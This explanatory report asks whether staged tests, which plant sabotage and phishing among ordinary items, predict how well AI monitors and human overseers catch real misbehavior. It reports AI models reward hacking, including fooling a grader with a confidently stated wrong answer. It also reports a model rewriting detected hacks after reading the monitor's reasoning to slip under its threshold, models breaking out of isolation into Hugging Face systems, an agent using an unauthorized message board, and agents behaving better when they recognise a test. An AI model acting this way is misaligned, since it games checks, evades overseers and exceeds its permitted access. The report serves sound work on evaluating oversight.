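# Whether staged sabotage tests predict how well overseers catch real agent misbehavior

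## What a staged test measures and what it is meant to predict

In a staged test, testers plant harmful items or actions among ordinary ones and count how many an overseer catches. The overseer may be a person, such as an airport screener or an auditor, or a program, such as a classifier that separates suspicious computer activity from harmless activity. Employers send their staff imitation phishing emails to see who spots them, and airport authorities plant mock weapons in luggage to test the screeners who watch the X-ray images. Developers of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools, now run similar tests. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic do this. The companies construct transcripts in which an agent takes a harmful action, such as sabotaging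 its assigned work, and check whether a second AI model, the monitor, flags them.

A monitor that catches 90% of the sabotage planted by testers could catch a similar share of real sabotage, or far less. It could also catch more, if the testers wrote subtle attacks and the real ones turn out clumsy. To narrow the range, we need to know what the 90% is a percentage of, and what else has to go right before a catch prevents harm.

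### Why testers plant the harm

The hit rate on real cases is the share of all harmful acts that the overseer caught. Ordinary records show how many acts it caught but not the total, because a missed act usually leaves no record. If an overseer caught nine harmful acts in a year, its log would be the same whether it missed one, for a hit rate of 90%, or ninety-one, for a hit rate of 9%. Real cases are also rare, so even a complete record might take years to yield a usable number.

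Planting solves both problems. Testers who insert 200 attacks know that there were 200, and they need not wait for them.

Comparing the overseer with another detector gives only weak evidence of how much real misbehavior it catches. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. As GovAI points out, outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. The monitor and the employees could both miss any number of the same cases, and the monitor would still flag everything the employees did.

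Researchers who build public benchmarks also have too few reliably labeled examples of misbehavior. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) call this the main difficulty in measuring AI monitors, so for *AutoMonitor-Bench* they assembled 1,505 instances of misbehavior, each paired with a harmless response to the same task.

### Hit rates, false alarms and the base rate

Four quantities recur in every field that uses staged tests. The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful. Hit rate and false-alarm rate describe the overseer. Precision describes the overseer together with the stream of items it happens to be watching, and Bayes' theorem connects them. With H for the hit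 rate, F for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate:

precision = (H × b) / [H × b + F × (1 − b)]

Take a classifier with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and give it a million items at three different base rates.

| Base rate | Harmful items | Caught | False alarms | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 95% | 49% |
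| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 95% | 0.9% |

The same classifier is used in every row. If only the base rate falls, the classifier's hit rate stays the same but its precision drops sharply. The top row has the same mix as AutoMonitor-Bench, where half the items are harmful by construction. An even mix is an efficient way to estimate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but a precision figure from the same test would not apply to a workplace where one action in ten thousand is harmful.

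*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines how the rarity of break-ins affects software that looks for them. Its example is a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records, so two records in 100,000 are intrusive. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 for its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, to reach two thirds. If its hit rate then drops to 70%, precision falls only to about 58%. If instead the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to around 2%, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. At low base rates, the false-alarm rate therefore affects precision far more than the hit rate does, though reports of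 staged tests tend to emphasize the hit rate.

Current practice in AI monitoring is far from meeting Axelsson's requirement. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, set its monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs. Fixing the false alarm rate makes it easier to compare monitors. But if one run in 10,000 involved real misbehavior, a monitor with that setting would raise about 500 false alarms for every real case, even if it caught every real case.

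### Sensitivity and criterion

A hit rate mixes two things: how well the overseer tells harmful items from harmless ones, and how much suspicion it needs before it flags one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, pulls them apart. In the account that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give of it, every item produces some internal level of evidence; for an overseer, think of it as suspicion. Harmful items produce more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap. The overseer flags whatever exceeds a cut-off, the criterion. Two formulas recover both properties from a test score:

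d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, written d' and read "d prime", is the distance between the average suspicion raised by harmful items and the average raised by harmless ones. An overseer with a d' of 0 cannot tell the two apart. The value c is the criterion's position relative to the neutral point halfway between the two averages. It is negative for an overseer that flags readily and positive for one that is reluctant to flag. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085 have z values of 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5.

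Suppose two monitors both catch 90% of planted sabotage. One flags 1% of harmless transcripts, which gives it a d' of about 3.6. The other flags 30% of them, which gives it a d' of about 1.8. The hit rate alone doesn't distinguish these monitors, and it would be 100% for a monitor that flagged everything.

The same arithmetic shows how the base rate can indirectly change a classifier's hit rate. The classifier in the table has a d' of about 4 and raises some 10,000 false alarms per million items. Suppose its operators respond by raising the threshold until only one harmless item in 10,000 sets it off. The d' stays the same and precision at the lowest base rate climbs from 0.9% to roughly 37%, but the hit rate falls from 95% to about 60%. A hit rate from a test run before that adjustment no longer describes the monitor in use. Human overseers' thresholds may shift without any deliberate adjustment,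 since people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

These calculations assume that the two ranges of suspicion follow normal curves with equal spread. As Stanislaw and Todorov note, testers cannot check this from a single pair of rates; they need graded ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. Very low false-alarm rates lie far out in the tail of the curve, where the result depends most on the assumption and there is the least data, so the 60% is only an illustration. If an overseer catches all 20 planted items, z(1) is infinite, and a common remedy is to count half a miss. That makes 20 out of 20 a hit rate of 97.5% and 200 out of 200 a hit rate of 99.75%, so d' depends partly on how many items the testers planted.

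### A repeatable score and a predictive one

Reliability is how closely a score would repeat if the same overseer took the test again. It depends partly on the number of planted items. An overseer that catches 18 of 20 has a hit rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. Planting more items makes the estimate more precise for the kinds of attack the testers planted, but doesn't show how well the overseer catches other kinds.

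Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance on the events the test stands for, which for AI agents means performance in real-world deployment (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). Reliability is necessary but not sufficient for predictive validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, explains that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out part of what it is supposed to cover. For example, a monitor tested every week on the same 200 transcripts of agents deleting files could score 90% each time and still be useless against an agent that quietly falsifies experimental results. Low reliability also limits how well a test can predict. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.49 can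 have a correlation of at most 0.7 with later behavior.

A staged test can also support a weaker or a stronger prediction: which overseer will catch more sabotage in the field, or how much each will catch. A test may rank two monitors correctly and still overstate how much both of them catch. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between them, but a company that argues its agents are safe because its monitor catches 90% of sabotage also needs that rate to hold in the field.

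The catch rate in a staged test can diverge from the real one at more than one step. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which benchmark makers turn an abstract idea such as safety into scenarios and then reduce the scenarios to outputs and numbers. In its survey, 68% of benchmarks relied on isolated, single-turn exchanges with a model. Those exchanges differ from a case in which an agent works for hours on a company's own code and spreads harm across dozens of innocent-looking steps.

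### From the act to the response

A flag prevents nothing by itself. Someone or something has to be watching when the harmful act happens, the watcher has to flag it, and a responder has to act on the flag before the damage is done. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

P(caught in time) = P(monitored) × P(flagged, if monitored) × P(acted on in time, if flagged)

If an organization monitors 90% of harmful acts, flags 80% of those and acts in time on half of the flags, it catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of harmful acts. A staged test that feeds transcripts straight to a monitor measures only the flagging rate. With the 90% monitor from the opening question and the other two rates unchanged, the organization would catch about 41%, even if the monitor's score carried over perfectly to real sabotage.

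*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the monitoring of AI agents inside companies into coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review. Its evidence on coverage shows why the first term has to count harmful acts rather than traffic. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitors did not run on those evaluations. If half of all harmful acts occur in unmonitored traffic, the first term is 0.5, however small a share of total traffic that is.

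The last term also failed. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know the board existed. OpenAI has since said that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Public test results seldom cover the later stages of oversight. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but GovAI observes that later filters can discard flagged transcripts and that Anthropic does not report how many planted attacks reach a human reviewer. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarization and human-review stages. GovAI proposes tracking planted attacks through every stage and publishing separate figures for the share of outputs monitored,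 the share of attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay between attack and detection.

Recognizing a threat and responding to it are separate skills in people too. Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, asked participants either to judge whether an email was phishing or to decide what to do with it, and performance differed between the two tasks. A test of how well people spot phishing may therefore not reliably predict how the same people handle their own email.

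Raising one term of the product can also lower another. Lowering a monitor's threshold makes it flag a larger share of harmful acts, but it also sends reviewers more false alarms, which makes them slower and more likely to dismiss the next alarm. Improving the score on the staged test can therefore lower the overall product.

### Four ways a test can mislead

An overseer's score on a staged test can differ from performance on real cases because of the test's design, the share of test cases that involve sabotage, participants' awareness that it is a test, or an adversary who adapts.

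A test's design matters because testers can plant only misbehavior they have thought of, and usually only what they can verify. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested its training monitoring on known reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a model its training reward without doing the task properly. The monitoring reliably caught about 90% of them, but there is no catch rate for tricks that nobody has catalogued yet. In one simple hack that it missed, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the model grading it accepted the answer. In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues kept an example of a model gaming its instructions only if two experts agreed on the label. This rule is sound, but it excludes the ambiguous cases that a monitor is most likely to get wrong. Yang and colleagues also trained a small monitor on easily produced kinds of misbehavior. It improved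 on similar cases, but not reliably on strategies it had not seen.

Misbehavior is far more common in most staged tests than in ordinary work, which affects precision, thresholds and human attention as described earlier. Awareness of the test can also distort the score. Staff who suspect a test may look harder than they normally do, and an AI agent that recognizes one may behave better than it otherwise would.

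An overseer may not have one fixed hit rate, because an adversary can adapt. When Anthropic had a model repeatedly rewrite its detected reward hacks, showing it the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of them ended up below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that condition unrealistically adversarial, and an agent in ordinary use would seldom get to read the monitor's reasoning. But some adversaries do get feedback on their attempts, such as a criminal who sends ten thousand phishing emails and learns which ones worked.

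## Three large workplace phishing trials: how the lure and the metric set the score

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails about once a month and use software to record who clicks the link, who enters a password and who reports the message. Employees who click usually land on a page that explains their mistake, which is called embedded training. Managers often treat the click rate as a measure of how well the workforce would resist real phishing. In three trials with more than 12,000 employees each, the results depended heavily on which email the testers sent and which action they counted.

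### Ten emails at one hospital system

The trial with the strongest control group took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed eight months of simulated phishing in 2023, with one email a month sent to each of 19,789 employees. The hospital had randomly assigned the employees to five groups of roughly 3,950 people. In four groups, a click led to a training page that was either static or interactive and either generic or tailored to the email. In the control group, a click led only to a "404" error page with no mention of phishing. A second random assignment varied the order of the emails so that no group got all the hard ones early.

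Ten different emails went out, and a click on the link counted as a failure.

| Subject of the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook account reset | 1.8% |
| Login account problem | 1.9% |
| Open enrollment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.0% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.2% |
| Docusign document | 9.6% |
| Building evacuation change | 10.3% |
| Traffic or parking ticket | 18.6% |
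| Dress code change | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy change | 30.8% |

The share of recipients fooled by the vacation email was 17 times the share fooled by the account reset email. The general theme doesn't explain the spread, since the open enrollment and vacation policy emails were both about benefits but their click rates differed by a factor of four.

Training changed the score far less than the choice of lure did. Employees in the four training groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a statistically significant difference. Replacing the vacation email with the account reset would lower the click rate by 29 percentage points without teaching employees anything. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between clicking and how recently an employee had completed the hospital's annual security course. One likely reason for the small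 training effect is that over half of the embedded training sessions ended within ten seconds.

Even the apparent benefit of training depended on the lure. On the login email, 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with about 1.1% of the trained groups, an apparent reduction of two thirds. On the vacation email, 31.0% of the control group and 30.8% of the trained groups clicked. A hospital that tested its staff with only one of these emails could have concluded that the training worked very well or that it did nothing, depending on which email it used.

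Without a control group, the hospital could have mistaken a weaker lure for an effect of training. If it had trained everyone, sent the vacation email in the first month and the account reset in the last, its click rate would have fallen from about 31% to about 2%, and the training would have seemed highly effective. Ho and colleagues suggest that changes in lure strength may explain why some earlier studies, which followed click rates over time without a control group, reported much larger benefits.

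A single email also understates how many people can be fooled. After the first month, 9.7% of employees had clicked. After the eighth, 56% had, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. If clicks had fallen on employees at random, at the trial's average of about 13% per email, roughly 64% would have clicked at least once. The lower actual figure suggests some repeat clicking, but the clicks were still spread widely across employees.

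These click rates apply only to emails that reach an inbox. The hospital set its mail filter to let the simulations through, but the filter would have stopped some real attacks.

### A scale for rating difficulty

If the lure matters this much, a click rate means little until we know how hard the email was to spot. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has illustrated the problem with click rates ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%. Its remedy is the Phish Scale, a procedure for rating an email's difficulty before looking at who clicked. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the steps.

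The rater first counts cues, which are features that could give the email away, such as a spelling mistake, a link that hides its true address, a generic greeting or a threat. The guide lists 23 types, and each instance counts separately, so five language errors make five cues. One to eight cues are rated "few", nine to fourteen "some" and fifteen or more "many", and more cues make an email easier to detect.

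The rater then scores premise alignment, which is how well the email's story fits the recipients' working lives. Five elements each get 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points:

premise alignment = workplace process + workplace relevance + fit with current events + worry about not clicking − earlier training or warnings

A total of 10 or below counts as weak alignment, 11 to 17 as medium, and 18 or more as strong. A table combines the two ratings.

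| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

A phishing email about a change to vacation policy might contain six cues and go out in spring, when staff are booking their summer leave. A rater might award 8, 6, 6 and 2 points for the first four elements and subtract 4 for general phishing training. The total is 18, so alignment is strong and the email is very difficult. Among contractors who get no paid vacation, the same email might score 2, 0, 2 and 0, minus 4, for a total of 0, which would make it only moderately difficult. Testers therefore can't carry a difficulty rating over from one workplace to another without rescoring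 the email for the new audience.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, applied the scale at a US financial technology firm. Each of 12,511 employees received one of nineteen emails, which the firm's security staff had rated as easy, medium or hard. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. A firm could therefore halve its click rate by switching from hard lures to easy ones. Rozema and Davis warn that organizations with a target click rate, such as around 2%, may reach it with easy emails that don't resemble the sophisticated attacks they face.

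The difficulty labels behind those three numbers are less reliable than the numbers themselves. In the published ratings, an email with an Excel attachment and one with a Word attachment each have 14 cues and identical scores on both parts of the scale, yet the first is labeled easy and the second hard. Another email, a vague notice about software vulnerabilities, is labeled hard despite having 18 cues and low alignment, a combination that NIST's table rates as least difficult. The emails labeled hard did fool more people, but that doesn't show that the NIST procedure, followed as written, would have sorted the emails the same way. The evidence is also weaker than the number of employees suggests, because only nineteen emails were compared, and one or two unusually persuasive ones in the hard group could account for much of the gap.

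A broader dataset gives the scale less support. Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues (2025), in *Different Seas, Different Phishes*, analyzed nearly 69,000 simulated phishing emails sent to 36 organizations, most of them in German-speaking countries. Recipients clicked on 8%, 9%, 7% and 11% of the emails in the four difficulty categories, ordered from least to most difficult. Click rates differed more by the story in the email, with 3% of recipients clicking on warnings that an account had been compromised and 12% clicking on limited offers and events. These comparisons aren't randomized, and single organizations dominate some categories. About 70% of the "very difficult" emails came from one campaign at one organization. The uneven pattern therefore gives little reason to trust the scale, though it doesn't refute it.

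The scale also does not fully match how employees behaved in two of these datasets. The fourth element of premise alignment raises an email's difficulty rating if it makes people worry about what will happen if they don't click. Yet alarming account emails were the least successful lures both in San Diego and in Braun and colleagues' data, perhaps because years of such warnings have taught people to distrust them. The San Diego traffic ticket, which also carried a threat, did much better, so worry probably makes some lures more effective and others less so.

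Rating every email's difficulty lets a firm compare this year's hard emails with last year's and notice if a falling click rate only reflects easier lures. But neither the ratings nor the simulation shows what mix of easy and hard emails real attackers will send. At the fintech click rates, employees would click on 7.8% of real attacks if 10% were hard and the rest easy, and on 14.2% if 90% were hard.

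The scale also depends on people agreeing about what counts as a cue. Braun and colleagues found the counting ambiguous because a rater could count a distracting passage once or once per sentence. Their two raters still reached substantial agreement overall. Rozema and Davis add that generative AI can write phishing emails without the traditional flaws. If most attacks have few cues, they fall in the top row of NIST's table, where the scale distinguishes only two levels of difficulty.

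Test sets for automated detectors tend to leave out premise alignment, the other half of the scale. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a synthetic email dataset for behavioral and machine-learning research, uses several of NIST's cue categories but omits alignment. Rating alignment requires knowing who will receive the email, whereas cues can be identified from the text alone.

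### Three trials, three verdicts on training

The fintech trial found no benefit from training. Among employees who had watched lectures, with or without interactive exercises, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group. The trained employees reported 9.7% of the emails, and the control group reported 8.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

But the control group had only 462 people, because the firm had to train almost everyone to meet its compliance obligations. With a group that small, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from about 2 points fewer clicks to about 3.5 points more. That range includes the 1.7-point benefit seen in San Diego, so the two trials are compatible. The fintech result rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

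The same shortage of untrained employees makes it hard to tell whether training helped more against difficult emails. Rozema and Davis estimate that training raised clicks on easy emails and lowered them on hard ones. They treat this pattern as unsupported, even though its p-value was 0.014, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Fewer than 200 untrained employees would have received a hard email, so the trial provides only weak evidence for or against this pattern.

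In the third trial, training appeared to do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) describes a 15-month study at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half saw a voluntary training page if they fell for one. The trained half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, compared with 2,155 in the untrained half. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half.

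Lain and colleagues used a questionnaire to look for an explanation. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. A false sense of security is plausible, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and the trial did not test that explanation directly. The result is also limited to a page that employees could close immediately. In a later experiment by the same group, trained employees did no better than those who received only a warning email, which suggests that the main benefit came from the reminder.

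The company's other treatment, a warning banner above the simulated emails, had a much larger effect. Two thirds of the participants, chosen at random, received a banner. They clicked on 3% to 4% of the emails, while employees without one clicked on about 10%. The trial's headline click rate of 5.7% is an average over all three conditions, so the difference between it and the fintech firm's 10.4% is mostly due to the banners rather than more careful staff.

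### Clicks, passwords and reports

A low click rate doesn't imply a high hit rate, because anyone who doesn't click counts as a success, even someone who was on holiday and never saw the email. At the fintech firm, about 90% of employees did not click, but only 9.6% reported the email, so at least 80% did neither. Many of those may never have looked at it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a study of 192,840 simulated emails sent to 19,341 employees, found that recipients opened only 35% of the emails for which tracking was on. In Braun and colleagues' data the figure was 29%, and nearly a third of the opened emails led to a click.

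The report rate is the closest equivalent of a hit rate in a phishing test. The table compares the metrics, and a dash means no figure is available.

| Per simulated email | Clicked | Went on to a dangerous action | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 13% | – | – |
| Rozema and Davis | 10.4% | – | 9.6% |
| Lain and colleagues | 5.7% | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| *Breaking Bad Email Habits* | 12.5% | 3.0%, where applicable | 5.6% |

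Which column matters depends on the attack. A click can be enough if the linked page exploits a flaw in the browser, but an attacker who wants a password needs the victim to type it in. The share of clickers who do so varies. In the campaigns where Braun and colleagues could record it, 43% of those who clicked submitted data. Lain and colleagues' figures imply 73%, which is too high because three of their eight emails carried attachments, and for those the company could detect only the dangerous action and counted it as the click too. Neither group of researchers knew whether the passwords were genuine.

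The same person can also fail on one metric and pass on another. In the untrained half of Lain and colleagues' trial, 6% of the employees who took a dangerous action immediately reported the email. They failed the click test but gave the security team the alert it needed to protect everyone else.

The reports are the only measure of false alarms in these tests. To judge whether staff can tell harmful from harmless mail, we need to know what other mail they reported.

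### A workforce as one detector

Lain and colleagues did collect data on reporting. The company added a reporting button to its email program for about 21,000 employees, including some outside the trial, and checked the emails they reported. The rate of reporting stayed steady over the 15 months. On average, about 10% of the reports on a simulated email arrived within five minutes of its delivery, 20% within fifteen and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

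The average accuracy of the reports was 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. This is a form of precision, and the totals suggest that it includes reports of the company's own simulations. Of the 7,191 reports about other emails, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters, which leaves about 18% for phishing and other malicious mail. Planting harmful emails raised their share of the inbox, which made reporters look more precise than they were on ordinary mail. The IT staff could still handle the reports at the lower precision, because an automated filter sorted them first and left about one and a half decisions a day. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

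A workforce can achieve this even though each member seldom reports anything. If each of n recipients reports an email with probability r, independently of the others, then

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each person has a 5% chance of reporting an attack, and a tenth of reports arrive within five minutes, then each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it within five minutes.

| Recipients | Chance of any report | Chance of a report within five minutes |
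|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Individually, these employees miss 95% of attacks, but a group of 100 misses almost none, though its first report will often take more than five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that an attack on 100 employees would draw between 8 and 25 reports, with one inside five minutes "with high probability". By the formula, the chance of a report that fast is about 55% at the low end of their range and 92% at the high end. Their estimate is also an extrapolation, because the company sent its simulations at random times and the researchers never observed a mass attack reaching everyone at once.

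The formula works for the attacker too. If each recipient has a 5% chance of clicking, an attack on 100 people is almost certain to get a click. What then matters is whether a report comes first and whether the security team can remove the remaining copies in time. Rozema and Davis measured the order of events for the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports. The first report preceded the first click for 52.9% of them. (Their abstract gives a range of 36% to 55% across experimental groups, which doesn't match their detailed results, where the groups range from 29% to 75%.)

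That is about what chance would produce. If clicks and reports follow the same timing, the first event is a report with probability r / (r + c), where r is the report rate and c is the click rate. The firm's overall rates were 9.6% for reports and 10.4% for clicks, which gives 48%. When a report did come first, the typical lead was only about half an hour, so a security team that reviews reports once a day would gain little from it.

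All of this arithmetic assumes that recipients act independently, and the lure is the most obvious reason they might not. Suppose each recipient has a 10% chance of reporting half of all attacks, while the other half use a trick that nobody recognizes. The average report rate is still 5%, but with 100 recipients the chance of at least one report is now about 50% rather than 99.4%, and adding another thousand recipients would barely raise it. In Lain and colleagues' trial, even the least reported email drew 832 reports, from about 6% of those who received it, so at least some recipients recognized each of the eight emails. But the company had designed them to resemble broad, typical campaigns, so they provide little evidence about an unfamiliar attack.

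Attackers can also choose whom to target. Employees who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the simulated emails, while those who mostly used one specialized program, such as shop staff, reported 7.6%. An attack on 20 people from the first group would draw at least one report 99% of the time, compared with about 79% for the second. These differences don't affect the formula's accuracy when an attack reaches a random sample of the staff, but they matter a great deal when it targets the department that reports least. If an attack targets a single executive, colleagues can't provide protection by reporting it.

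*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a twelve-month simulation with more than 13,000 emails, spread them out to reduce the risk that employees would warn one another. This gives a cleaner measure of each individual but leaves out the warnings that would happen in a real mass attack. A warning could stop several people from clicking, but it could also reduce the number of formal reports if everybody assumes that a colleague has already reported the email. Trials with staggered emails can't show which effect is larger.

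### What an AI monitor's score should come with

When a monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage, the testers may have chosen easy cases, just as they may have when 90% of a workforce did not click. Developers should therefore publish the hit rate for each kind of planted action and a difficulty rating made before the test. NIST's two-part design adapts fairly naturally to this. Cues would be suspicious traces in the transcript, such as a stated intention to deceive or an edit to a file unrelated to the task. Premise alignment would be how well the harmful act fits the agent's assigned job. An agent that deletes security logs while cleaning up a disk should be harder to catch than one that deletes them while translating a manual.

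Human raters may misjudge what is difficult for a model, just as raters scoring the fourth element of the Phish Scale may misjudge what persuades employees. A more objective option is to keep one older monitor unchanged and run it on every new set of planted actions. The share it misses is then a common measure of difficulty.

The unchanged monitor also serves as the control. Suppose a developer retrains its monitor, tests it on a new set of planted attacks, and finds that the hit rate has risen from 80% to 90%. If the old monitor also scores 90% on the new set, the attacks got easier and the retraining didn't help. Such comparisons are much easier with software than with people, because two monitors can read the same transcripts. Human reviewers remember what they have seen, so a company testing whether a new tool helps them would have to assign it at random to enough people. Ho and colleagues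 calculated that they needed about 2,100 employees per group for a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference in click rates. Few AI companies will have that many reviewers, although each reviewer can judge many transcripts.

Finally, evaluators should state whether a score describes one monitor reading one action, a monitor reading a whole run, or a monitor and its human reviewers together. A monitor might flag 5% of harmful steps and 1% of harmless ones. If its decisions were independent, it would flag at least one step in 99.4% of runs with 100 harmful steps, and in 63% of entirely harmless runs of the same length. A report that gave the 99.4% run-level hit rate beside the 1% step-level false-alarm rate would make this weak monitor look excellent.

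Repeated calls to one monitor are also less likely to be independent than the judgments of different employees in an office. Employees differ in their experience, their duties and how suspicious they are, but calls to the same model share the same training, so an excuse that gets past the monitor at the first step will probably get past it at the fiftieth. Adding copies of one monitor may therefore help very little, whereas a different kind of monitor, or a person with different information, can catch what the first one consistently misses. Measuring how much each addition helps requires giving the whole group the same planted attacks and counting how many get past every member.

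## Experiments that told some participants they were being tested

Employees in the workplace trials knew at most that their employer sometimes sends fake phishing emails. People who sign up for an experiment on spotting sabotage in AI transcripts know that there is sabotage to find. If that knowledge makes them better at finding it, the experiment will overstate how many harmful actions they would catch on an ordinary working day. Phishing researchers have measured this effect by telling only some of their participants what the study was about.

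### One inbox, two sets of instructions

In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 participants to role-play someone working through an inbox of 50 emails, half of them phishing. The researchers told 58 participants that the study was assessing how well people identify phishing, and did not mention phishing to the other 59. Participants could mark each email for follow-up, leave it in the inbox, delete it, or delete it and block the sender. Deleting a phishing email or keeping a genuine one counted as correct.

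The informed participants handled phishing emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. Their sensitivity rose, meaning they got better at telling phishing from genuine emails rather than just becoming more suspicious of everything.

Suppose a reviewer who doesn't know about a test catches 60% of harmful transcripts and flags 20% of harmless ones. Learning about the test could raise the catch rate to 80% in two ways.

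| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the test | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Aware, and only more suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Aware, and only better at telling them apart | 80% | 8% | 2.3 | 0.3 |

If awareness only makes the reviewer more suspicious, testers can correct for it. The d' of 1.1 still holds at work, so testers who know that the reviewer flags 20% of harmless transcripts there can calculate the hit rate, which is 60%. If awareness raises sensitivity, the correction fails. Testers who measured a d' of 2.3 and combined it with the 20% false-alarm rate would predict a hit rate of 92% at work instead of the true 60%. Parsons and colleagues' result is closer to the second case, so reporting d' alongside the hit rate doesn't remove the effect of awareness.

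The extra time may explain part of the improvement. In *Do Users Focus on the Correct Cues to Differentiate Between Phishing and Genuine Emails?* (2015), Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues had five experts rate the same 50 emails. Phishing and genuine emails differed most clearly in their links, whose legitimacy the experts rated at an average of 2.0 out of 5 for phishing emails and 4.2 for genuine ones. Professional design and legal disclaimers were about equally common in both, yet they affected how accurately the uninformed participants handled an email. Those participants were right about only 42% of urgent emails. Checking a link takes longer than noticing a logo, so people who expect phishing may spend the extra time on links, the more useful clue. The experiment did not test that explanation. Technical knowledge alone was evidently not enough, since participants with formal training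 in information systems did worse overall.

Part of the improvement could also come from how participants understood the task. An uninformed participant might delete a genuine shopping email because it is boring, whereas an informed one would be more likely to delete an email only if they thought it was phishing. The informed group would then score better even if both groups were equally good at recognizing phishing. Parsons and colleagues accept that their scoring may not always reflect whether participants thought an email was genuine, though they cite a separate study in support of the scoring.

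Both groups also knew they were in an experiment, so the comparison shows the effect of knowing the subject of a test but provides little evidence about the effect of being observed. *The design of phishing studies* (Parsons, McCormac and colleagues, 2015) concludes that studies that directly ask people to identify phishing may not represent real users, who seldom get reminders of the risk. The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on the same kind of role-play with 117 participants and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

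### When everyone is already looking

Canfield et al. seem at first to have found the opposite. In the first of their two experiments, they told only some participants what share of the emails were phishing. They also varied whether participants judged each email before or after deciding what to do with it. Neither change detectably affected performance. They found a difference only between the two tasks, judging and deciding.

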